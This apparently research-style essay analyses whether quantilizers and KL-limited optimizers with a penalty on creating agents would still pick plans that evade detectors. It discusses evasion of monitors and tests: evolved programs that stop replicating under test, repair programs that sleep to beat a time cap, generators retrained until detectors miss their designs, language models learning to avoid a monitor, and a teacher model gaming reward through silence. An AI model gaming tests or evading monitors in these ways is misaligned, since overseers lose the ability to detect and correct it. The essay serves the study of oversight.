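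Richens and Everitt prove that a policy with a wide enough range must encode a causal model of its environment. They do this by changing the environment in known ways and observing where the policy's decision switches.

Suppose a shop stocks either heaters or fans, and earns 1 if its choice suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. The weather is cold with probability 0.8, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter tells the shop that a machine will force warm weather with probability p and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the chance of cold becomes 0.8 × (1 − p). The best policy is to stock heaters until p reaches 0.375, where the chance of cold falls to one half, and then switch to fans. An experimenter who sees the switch at 0.375 can calculate the original chance of cold as 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

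If the policy's expected utility can fall short of the best possible by up to 0.05, a shortfall called regret, the switch may come early or late, and the estimate will lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all environments of the kind they study, optimal decisions under every mixture of such changes determine the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect utility, including hidden ones. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. They also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

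The theorem applies only to a policy that does well under a large set of changes and whose decision doesn't influence the environment, just as the shop's choice doesn't influence the weather. A subagent in a warehouse does influence its environment, so the theorem doesn't directly apply, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers policies that act over many steps in environments they can fully observe. It proves that any such policy with bounded regret on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state, encodes an accurate predictive model of that environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to partially observed environments and to less general agents.

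These results make it hard to dismiss a capable frozen policy as a list of reactions. But a system can contain a world model without pursuing a goal, as a weather simulator does. Recovering the model with the 2025 theorem requires knowing the goal as well as the policy, and finding the goal with the behavioural detector requires a model of the environment, so a designer who has only an unfamiliar network lacks what each method requires. The theorems also don't cover a narrow policy that works well in only one warehouse.

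### Strong chess without search

Researchers have tested, mostly in games, whether a network merely encodes such information or also uses it to look ahead.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 270 million parameters that learned chess from 10 million human games. The chess engine Stockfish had labelled the positions with about 15 billion estimates of how good each legal move was. In play, the network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without exploring the moves that could follow. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

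The network and the rule for choosing a move form the same kind of loop as the generator, predictor and comparator in the warehouse. Each turn, the loop selects one of about 30 legal moves, which amounts to roughly 5 bits of selection.

In a tournament among engines, search still raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero's policy network from 2292 to 2858, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 96%. The 270-million-parameter network was rated 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version used to train it. These results show how much a frozen network can achieve without explicit search, but not how it does so.

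### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Leela's policy network, which keeps a separate set of activations (internal values) for each square of the board. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. Here each player's turn counts as one move, so the starting player's second turn is the third move.

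They first replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting one number in this component, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability from 50% to 18%. Finally, a simple probe predicted the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

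This is strong evidence that Leela uses look-ahead on hard puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it represents more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

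Sokoban gives clearer evidence because researchers can read whole plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned from reward alone, without a built-in planning routine or model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained small probes to read from the network whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. Altering the plans changed what the network did.

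In parallel work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Editing the planned direction of a box changed the network's action to match in 49% of cases on average. The figure was 83% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a case as a success if the edit worked for any direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. The network also sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so.

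The two groups disagree about whether this is search. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network stored such values, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense.

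*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced much of the mechanism in the weights. Groups of activations called path channels each mark the squares from which a box or the player will move in a particular direction. Some weights extend these paths one square at a time, and so encode part of what a move does. Obstacles send a negative signal back along a path, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can emerge. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

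Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

Nobody seems to have run the causal detector on this network, but it would probably class the network as a device, even though the network makes plans, revises them and carries them out. The network's knowledge of what a push does is in its frozen weights, so if each push began to move a box two squares instead of one, the network would presumably go on planning for one.

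### Could inspection replace the behavioural test?

A detector that looked for planning would handle some of these cases better than either of the other two. It could flag the Sokoban network but not the thermostat, without considering who made them, and its result wouldn't depend on whether the weights were frozen.

But finding a planner inside a network doesn't show that the planner controls it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's policy network would choose at each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked much as it does in solved puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The late layers then overrode the answer, usually replacing a sacrifice or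 an attack with a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A penalty based on inspection could therefore penalize a network for look-ahead that doesn't determine its output. Exempting such a network would be risky, though, because a small adjustment recovered most of the overridden answers.

The methods also depend on knowing what to look for. In chess and Sokoban, researchers knew the goal, could guess that future moves would matter, and worked with networks whose activations line up with the squares of the board. A warehouse scheduler might represent its plans in terms that nobody has thought to probe for. Even in Sokoban, 21 of the network's 96 channels had no clear interpretation, so failing to find a plan is weak evidence that there isn't one.

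Inspection also relies on behaviour as evidence. Researchers established that these plans mattered by editing them and observing what the network did next. For now, inspection could reasonably supplement a behavioural test of a finished network, but it can't replace one.

An inspection for look-ahead would also miss an optimizer that has already finished planning. Chess players prepare opening books, which list good replies to known positions. An AI could do the same for a warehouse by working out the best response to every likely situation and storing the results in a table, which would itself do no look-ahead. The causal detector would miss the table too, because it wouldn't adapt if the world changed. Only the behavioural detector might flag it.

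## Whether evasive plans occur in the base distribution without any intent to evade

A programmer could build the three-part loop, the frozen scheduler or the table of prepared responses without having heard of a detector. A mild optimizer that draws its plans from a base distribution may pick one by chance if the distribution contains it. The distribution's contents depend on the source the designers use, which could be a record of what people have done, a model trained to imitate people, or a prior that favours simple programs.

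### Plans that people have carried out

A company might have records of several thousand past warehouse projects and give each one equal probability. Many will have involved software, which engineers have ordinary reasons to build in forms that a detector would miss.

Software engineers tend to split a large system into services so that different teams can maintain them and one can fail without stopping the rest. The resulting plan can be fragmented, with one service forecasting demand, another setting prices and another ordering stock.

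Engineers also usually freeze a trained model before they release it. A model that keeps learning can pick up errors from bad data, and its faults are hard to reproduce once it has changed. But the causal detector classes a frozen model as a device.

Timing can hide an optimizer too. Heavy calculations often run at night, when computers would otherwise be idle, so a detector that runs during working hours may find only a program that looks up the previous night's answers. Many programs also have a test mode, which prevents trial runs from, for example, sending real orders to suppliers. In test mode, a scheduler might print a standard timetable without doing any planning. This is almost exactly what the scheduling box in the earlier examples does, except that the programmers added the test mode to prevent accidents.

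None of these habits depends on anyone knowing about a penalty. A large share of human plans that create optimizers would therefore probably pass a detector that tests parts individually, looks for adaptation, or runs only in a test environment.

Plans made without intent to evade are easier to catch in one respect, because people write them for their colleagues to read. The project document for the three services would probably state that they are meant to raise profit, and the manual would mention the test mode. A detector that read these documents could flag plans that a behavioural test missed. Combining detectors also works better against plans that evade by accident than against plans designed to evade. If two detectors each miss half of the agent-creating plans for unrelated reasons, together they miss only a quarter, whereas a planner trying to evade them could work around both. The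 reasons are probably at least partly related, though, since engineers often split, freeze and schedule the same system.

Nobody appears to have counted how often plans in a large set of human records create optimizers, or measured how many of those optimizers a particular detector would miss. MIRI's suggestion that delegating to a maximizer could count as "bizarre" under a base distribution and the remark in *Mild optimization* about lazy humans building an AI are both guesses about this frequency. Both may be right, because they concern different kinds of optimizer. Human records probably contain many weak optimizers, such as programs that find the cheapest delivery route, and few or no powerful maximizers with no restrictions.

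Some dangerous plans should be missing from records of human behaviour. In the discussion under *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a forum post about planning for the worst case, one participant observed that people are presumably not quantilizers, so they don't "modify yourself to stop being a quantilizer". But the record could still include creating a successor agent. The participant then imagined a record in which people build quantilizing agents and ordinary optimizers equally often, and saw no reason why a quantilizer would favour building quantilizing agents.

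### Imitations of people

A record covers only situations that have already come up. For a new warehouse, designers would need a model that predicts what people would do there, and the model's quality affects what the distribution contains.

A very accurate model might predict with near certainty that this manager, on this morning, will order another forklift, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could restore some variety by changing small details of the situation, such as by listing the manager's options in a different order or making the room slightly colder. The manager could easily have thought of the resulting plans. A less accurate model produces plenty of variety, but much of it comes from the model's errors.

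Small errors in imitating people can greatly change how often a model produces rare plans. Suppose people would build an unrestricted maximizer in 1 of every 10,000 warehouse plans. The model imitates them perfectly 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it produces plans of its own, 5% of which build such a maximizer. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 6 in 10,000, and about five-sixths of the maximizer-building plans come from the model's errors. Most errors would probably be useless plans, but a quantilizer ranks those low, so the errors that matter are the ones that score well.

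A model trained on text also learns from what people write, which differs from what they do. Programmers publish a lot of code that hardly anyone runs, while a manager who solves a problem with a phone call may leave no written record. The model might therefore propose automation more often than people choose it. It would also copy engineering habits, and could add a test mode to a scheduler because schedulers in its training data have one. These tendencies are a more ordinary source of evasive plans than the deceptive AI posing as a human that *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns about, and probably a more common one.

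### Programs weighted by simplicity

Designers who want to avoid both records and imitation could define the base distribution with a formula, such as a simplicity prior, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Orseau and colleagues suggested the same weighting for devices. A comment under *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argues, starting from the assumptions behind quantilization, that such a prior is a poor starting point.

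The post concerns an AI whose utility function may be wrong. If U is the function the AI has and V is the true one, quantilizing is the best choice in the worst case for an AI that believes only this about V:

Σ ν(plan) × |U(plan) − V(plan)| ≤ ε

Here ν is the base distribution and ε is a small number. The error may be huge for some plans as long as it is small on average, an assumption that *Another view of quantilizers* also describes. An AI that believes this benefits from spreading its choice over many good plans, because the error could be concentrated in whichever single plan looks best. The post proves that an AI planning for the worst case can update its set of possible utility functions so that it never expects to do better by rewriting itself to pursue something else.

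The commenter thought this was the wrong kind of stability to prove. They argued that an ordinary quantilizer is already reflectively stable, in roughly the sense used here, if the inequality holds. No term in the sum can be negative, so no plan can contribute more than ε. For example, a plan that builds a maximizer might look excellent (U = 1) but be disastrous (V = −99). The gap is 100, so if ε is 0.01, the plan's base probability can't exceed 1 in 10,000. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all plans that bad, whether or not a detector would flag them. Assuming the inequality therefore means assuming that harmful optimizers are rare, and the commenter complained that the post hid most of the difficulty in that assumption.

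The assumption looks doubtful under a simplicity prior. According to the commenter, simple priors don't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from other policies, so policies that create optimizers always account for most of the probability in some region at the top of the ranking. The usual way to achieve something difficult is to set up a new optimization procedure, which by default lacks the original's safeguards.

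An invented warehouse shows how this can happen. It receives 1,000 kinds of order and has four possible responses to each.

| Program | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the same response | 20 bits | Poor |
| Look up the best response in a table | 2,000 bits | Best possible |
| Write and start a planner that works out the best response | 500 bits | Best possible |

The table needs 2 bits for each kind of order if the best responses follow no pattern. A random draw from the prior will almost never create the planner, because the one-line rule has 2^480 times the planner's weight. But among programs that get the best possible result, the planner has 2^1,500 times the weight of the table. An optimizer can therefore be extremely rare in the base distribution and still hold nearly all the weight among the top-ranked programs. A quantilizer's chance of drawing an optimizer depends heavily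 on how far down the ranking it samples, which the next section covers.

The commenter's "always" seems too strong. If a short rule already gets the best possible result, as "lock the doors at night" might for a simple security task, the rule will outweigh any planner even among the top-scoring programs. The argument applies to tasks where good results need many different decisions and a planner is much shorter than a list of those decisions. Nobody seems to have tested the argument by sampling programs from a simplicity prior and counting the optimizers.

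The comment also does not address which of these optimizers a detector would miss. Under a simplicity prior, deliberate disguise lowers a program's weight because it takes extra bits. If an instruction to wait until after the test takes 10 bits, the waiting planner has about a thousandth of the weight of the plain one. Freezing the planner's formula may have the opposite effect. If the code that refits the formula every night takes 30 bits, leaving it out multiplies the program's weight by about a billion, and the causal detector then misses the planner. This holds only if the fixed formula is short. If writing out the right formula takes 100 bits more than starting with a crude one and learning, the planner that learns is the shorter program. So a simplicity prior probably contains few optimizers that disguise themselves during a test, but it could contain many that pass because of how they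 are built.

### Can anyone know that a base distribution is safe?

The participant who had raised the point about successor agents pictured the base distribution differently. In their view, it would describe an agent already known to be acceptably safe, such as people working in a particular setting through a particular user interface, and the designers would choose which behaviours to include. The commenter had been imagining a much broader distribution, from which the designers would exclude the behaviours they didn't want.

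The commenter then asked how anyone could know that the reference agent was safe. If experience were the only way to find out, designers would have to run the agent in the world many times, and those runs would include its most dangerous behaviours. To be 95% confident that dangerous plans have a probability below 1 in 10,000, for example, designers would need about 30,000 runs without a single dangerous one. If the true probability were exactly 1 in 10,000, they should expect three dangerous runs in those 30,000. The commenter also thought that allowing only known behaviours would limit the AI's capabilities too much.

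Human records partly answer the first objection, because people have already carried out the recorded plans and everyone has lived with the results. The participant accepted that this works only in limited contexts, where it makes no difference whether a human or a machine is acting. The safety of a plan can also change over time. "Have the best available software run the schedule" was a fairly harmless instruction when the best available software sorted a list, but it could later produce a capable optimizer. Records of how plans turned out with the tools of their day therefore may not support the quantilizer's assumption, which is about how those plans would turn out now.

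### Selection without a planner

Ordinary engineering might lead a plan to evade a detector by coincidence. Selection can also produce a system that behaves differently under test, even though selection doesn't plan ahead. A clear example comes from digital evolution, in which researchers let computer programs reproduce with random changes and keep the more successful ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them, including one by Charles Ofria.

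Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster. He wanted to separate this advantage from robustness against harmful mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. After each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant in a separate test to measure how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

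Replication rates stayed level at first, as he had expected, and then began to rise. They rose because the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. As a result, they appeared not to replicate at all in the test. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

No organism needed to understand what a test was. Lehman and colleagues don't trace the individual mutations, but plausibly some organism's descendants happened to stop replicating on those particular inputs. This would rarely have slowed them in the normal environment, where the inputs varied. The system would then have deleted faster mutants everywhere except among these descendants.

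Ofria responded by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster.

More tests would have made this harder but not impossible. If each mutant faced ten tests, an organism that performed the task half the time would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. One that performed it a tenth of the time would still have about a 35% chance of passing all ten, although it would gain less from the task.

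Unlike the first trick, the second doesn't depend on the organisms behaving differently in the test. It could work even if there were no gap between tests and real use, so Santos-Grueiro's limit on that gap gives no protection against it. Each test was too small a sample of a random behaviour. A detector that gave every plan one short trial would have the same weakness, even if the trial were a perfect copy of real use.

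Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. He could do this because the organisms were already running, so the same solution won't work for a penalty on plans.

In another of the experiments, researchers wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison, but food and poison always appeared in alternating order. The networks that evolved had almost no connections. They ignored the objects and predicted the opposite of the last result. Shuffling the order fixed this because it left no pattern to exploit, whereas Ofria's organisms could still gain from getting lucky once after randomization.

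Researchers imposed a small version of Armstrong's cap on computer cycles when they limited the processor time of programs that GenProg, an evolutionary repair tool, was used to fix. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping used no processor time, so the programs stayed within the limit and did no work.

Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often selection produces this kind of behaviour. The experiments also tested for speed, height or correct output, not agency. They do show that a test can select for systems that pass it for the wrong reason, without anyone or anything intending this.

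### Training the generator against the detector

Ofria tested his organisms at every mutation, whereas the engineers who split their software into services never faced a detector. The argument that evasive plans occur in the base distribution without any intent to evade depends on this difference, so it fails if the designers have trained whatever generates that distribution against the same detector that the penalty uses.

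Suppose a generator proposes two scheduler designs that both create an optimizer and earn the same profit. Initially, the rare design makes up 1 in every 1,000 proposals and the common design makes up the rest. The detector flags the common design half the time and the rare one only 5% of the time. If the designers retrain the generator each round to imitate only the proposals that passed, the odds of the rare design against the common one grow by a factor of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, per round.

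| Rounds of retraining | Share of the rare design | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 67% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 95% |

Using the detector once to remove flagged plans from an old record changes very little, but using it 20 times makes it nearly useless against this generator, even though neither design was meant to evade anything. The example also leaves out new designs. A generator that varied its proposals, as mutation varied Ofria's organisms, might produce a scheduler that passed every time.

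Designers could unintentionally train against the detector by including the penalty in the generator's reward, or by trying several generators and keeping the one whose plans the detector flags least often. Language models trained against a monitor can similarly learn to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

Even records of human actions can come to reflect efforts to avoid the detector. If a company requires special approval for any project the detector flags, its staff will soon learn which kinds of project don't need that approval, and later records will contain more of them. Lehman and colleagues describe the same pattern in human institutions, where a measure becomes corrupted once people are under pressure to score well on it. A simplicity prior avoids this problem as long as nobody adjusts its formula in response to the detector, but its top end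 may still consist mostly of optimizers.

Human records from before the detector existed are therefore the least likely to be contaminated, but they are also the most out of date. Designers who need newer records could check them for contamination by comparing the detector's miss rate on old and new plans. To measure a miss rate, though, they need another way to tell which plans create agents.

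## How mild optimization and the penalty change the probability of an evasive plan

Even if designers knew how common evasive plans were in the base distribution, they would still have to work out how often the system picks one. Choosing by score makes some plans more likely than they were in that distribution, and the penalty changes the scores.

### The quantilizer's bound

A q-quantilizer draws only from the top fraction q of its base distribution. To make the probabilities of those plans add up to 1, it divides each of them by q. A plan in the top fraction therefore becomes 1/q times as likely as before, a plan below the cutoff gets probability 0, and a plan that straddles the cutoff falls in between. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the resulting rule:

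probability of choosing a plan ≤ base probability of the plan / q

If all evasive plans together have base probability p, summing the rule's bound over them shows that the quantilizer picks one with probability at most p/q. If p is 1 in 100,000 and q is 0.01, that probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

Taylor's original result, as MIRI summarizes it, is that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The p/q bound is the special case where every evasive plan has cost 1 and every other plan has cost 0. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are evasive.

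The bound p/q also holds for any ranking of plans, so mistakes in the utility function or the penalty cannot push the probability of an evasive plan above it. A better detector lowers p, and therefore the bound, because fewer agent-building plans escape detection.

A maximizer has no such bound. If the best unflagged plan is evasive, the maximizer always picks it, even if its base probability is one in a trillion. A system that draws N plans and keeps the best falls between the two. It can pick an evasive plan only if it draws one, and the chance of that is at most N × p. If p is 1 in 100,000, this bound is 0.1% for a hundred draws, the same as for the 0.01-quantilizer, but a million draws will almost certainly include an evasive plan.

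The bound gives no protection once q is as small as p, because evasive plans could then fill the whole top fraction. It also holds only for an ideal quantilizer. Carey approximated one by training networks to imitate the best human demonstrations of three simple control tasks and games, where the score given to the system differed from the true goal. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than systems trained to maximize the score. But only one of them, with q = 0.01 in a hopping task, substantially beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The pinball game had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% is about four games. A network trained on so few games may do things that appear in none of them, and the bound doesn't cover those.

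### Rejecting flagged plans or lowering their rank

The penalty can be applied in two similar-sounding ways that give very different results. In this invented case, q is 0.01, plans that build agents have 90% of the probability in the top 1%, and the detector misses 5% of those plans. Out of every 1,000 plans drawn from the top 1%, 100 build no agent, 855 build an agent that the detector flags, and 45 are evasive.

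The designers could reject any plan the detector flags and have the quantilizer draw again. Of the 1,000 draws, 145 would pass the detector, and 45 of those (31%) would be evasive.

They could instead subtract the penalty before ranking the plans. A large enough penalty pushes the flagged plans out of the top 1%, and other plans take their place. If all the replacements are agent-free, evasive plans make up 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%.

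The results differ because rejection shrinks the pool. The surviving plans make up only 0.145% of the base distribution, so the system behaves like a quantilizer with q = 0.00145, and its bound loosens from 100 to about 690 times the base probability. Lowering the rank of flagged plans keeps the pool at 1%. Both methods reduce the overall chance of an agent, which was 90% without a penalty, but rejection raises the chance of an evasive plan from 4.5% to 31%.

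| Miss rate | Evasive share if flagged plans are rejected | Evasive share if flagged plans drop in rank |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 45% |
| 5% | 31% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.45% |

In this example, rejection needs a detector with about a tenth of the miss rate to do as well as re-ranking. False alarms also raise the share of evasive plans more under rejection. If the detector wrongly flagged half of the agent-free plans, that share would rise from 31% to 47% under rejection, whereas under re-ranking other agent-free plans could replace the flagged ones.

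The 4.5% figure depends on which plans move up to refill the quantilizer's pool. If the same mix of plans continued further down the ranking, the quantilizer would have to draw from about the top 6.9%, which would bring in more evasive plans and make their share 31% again. This is still within the bound, because p is larger in that case.

Re-ranking also lowers performance somewhat, because the replacements scored lower than the plans they replace. Designers who want to keep only the very best plans will be tempted to use rejection instead.

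### Many choices, and plans made of many choices

The chance of getting at least one evasive plan grows with the number of plans. If each plan has a 0.1% chance of being evasive, the chance of at least one evasive plan among 1,000 independent ones is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 4.5% per plan, the chance reaches one half after about 15 plans. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 plans, each plan's chance must be no more than about 1 in 100,000, which for q = 0.01 requires p to be no more than about 1 in 10 million.

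The problem is worse if an evasive plan consists of many separate choices. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In an invented example, an AI makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about warehouse software over a month, and each answer is equally likely in the base distribution. One sequence of answers assembles an optimizer, and that sequence has a base probability of about 1 in a million.

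If the AI quantilizes over whole months with q = 0.5, it picks that sequence with probability at most two in a million. If it instead quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.5, it takes the better-scoring answer every time, so it is certain to assemble the optimizer if adding the next part scores better at each step. This happens even though no single answer becomes more than twice as likely.

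The commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* who questioned its account of stability suggested a way around this. The AI could compute the distribution produced by quantilizing over complete policies, then draw each action from it, conditional on the actions already taken. The factor would then stay at 1/q for the whole sequence. But the AI would have to evaluate complete policies before its first step, and the commenter saw finding an efficient way to choose just the next few actions as one of the core unsolved problems.

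### Limiting the average divergence

Developers of language models usually restrain a system differently. They train it to earn reward and charge it for moving away from a base model, measuring the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q is the base distribution over plans and P is the system's new distribution. The result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every plan it keeps by 1/q, so its divergence is ln(1/q), or slightly less if a plan straddles the cutoff. A budget of 1 nat corresponds to q of about 0.37.

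Suppose a system moves a share α of its probability onto evasive plans and scales down everything else in proportion. Its divergence is

α × ln(α / p) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α) / (1 − p))

With p at 0.00001, this reaches 1 nat when α is about 12%. The quantilizer with the same maximum divergence limits the plan's probability to p/q, about 0.003%, which is more than 4,000 times lower.

| Base probability p | Most that 1 nat permits | Most that a quantilizer with q ≈ 0.37 permits |
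|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.0027% |
| 1 in 100 million | 7% | 0.0000027% |

KL divergence is an average, so a system can use all the divergence it is allowed on one kind of plan and leave the rest almost unchanged. The divergence needed to boost a plan also grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Making evasive plans a thousand times rarer cuts the quantilizer's limit on their probability by a factor of a thousand, but it cuts the KL limit by less than half.

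These are the most that each rule permits, and a system may stay well below them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives what the best policy does when training subtracts β times the divergence from the reward R:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(R / β)

An evasive plan with p = 0.00001 would reach a probability of 12% if it outscored everything else by about 9.5 times β. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no plan can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely, but there is no such limit if rewards are unbounded. The limit is 2.7 for β = 1, the same as for the quantilizer above, and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

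In the formula, a large agent-creation penalty reduces the weight of flagged plans to almost nothing and leaves the proportions among all other plans unchanged, which is the same as rejecting flagged plans after sampling. If a system put 90% of its probability on agent-building plans before the penalty, and the penalty missed 5% of them, the system would choose an evasive plan 31% of the time, assuming β stayed the same.

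### Scores that are badly wrong

The problem gets worse if some plans' scores are greatly overestimated. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no divergence.

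The more extreme a scoring error is, the less the plan distribution has to diverge from the base distribution to exploit it. Suppose plans overrated by 1,000 points have a base probability of 1 in a billion. Giving them 1% of the probability raises the average score by 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If plans overrated by a million points have a base probability of 1 in 10^18, giving them 0.001% raises the average by the same 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats.

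Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case where the score becomes very high but the true utility is no better than the base model's. They prove that this can also happen when a system keeps only plans above a rising score threshold, which is roughly what a quantilizer does as q shrinks. With heavy-tailed errors, a quantilizer may therefore gain no true utility from being more selective, though its bound on evasive plans still holds at any given q.

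Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They prove that a KL penalty can work well when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, but they doubt that independence holds in practice. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Because the base model would almost never write the exact text of the best example, a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and it would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Raising the probability of an evasive plan that an engineer might plausibly propose would require far less divergence.

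### When the base distribution imitates people

Evasive plans can be much more common in an imperfect imitation of trusted people than among those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that imperfect imitation undermines a KL limit. In their simplest example, the trusted person never takes some action, the imitator takes it occasionally, and the trained system copies the imitator exactly. The system then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

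Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the people it imitates and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two because they have made the same predictions so far. If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the variants keep about a billionth of the weight. A system can then pursue the reward with certainty after the event, with a total divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats.

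A quantilizer does better here, though p has the same lower limit. With 30 bits and q = 0.01, the bound cannot fall below about 1 in 11 million, however much data the imitator has seen. The variants closely resemble the subagents that behave like devices until the test is over.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the trained system played a teacher that earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments) had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and staying silent afterwards used very little.

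A factor of e^10 is about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the one trained with a 20-nat budget in 89% of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, so a low divergence per token, such as the 0.08 nats that results from spreading 20 nats over 256 tokens, is little reassurance.

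The experiment supports part of the theory. It shows a system redirecting an imitator to silence, a simple behaviour that is rare in people. But silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the claim that reward-seeking policies are themselves simple remains untested. The teacher also didn't create any agents.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model that still fits the data well enough and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. With high probability, the true model of the people is among them, in which case the imitator never overestimates how likely the people are to take an action. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. A quantilizer built on this imitator would have a p no higher than the people's own rate, as long as it used the leftover probability to ask for help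 instead of spreading it among its plans. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computation.

### Stability, if the errors are small

A quantilizer is also arguably reflectively stable under the condition from *infrafunctions and robust optimization* that its utility function is wrong by at most ε on average over the base distribution. In the earlier example with ε at 0.01, disastrous plans that looked excellent had a base probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such plans at most 1% of the time.

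However, one percent per choice is not very stable. The average error among the plans the quantilizer picks can be as large as ε/q, which here is 1, the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1. The guarantee is useful only if ε is much smaller than q.

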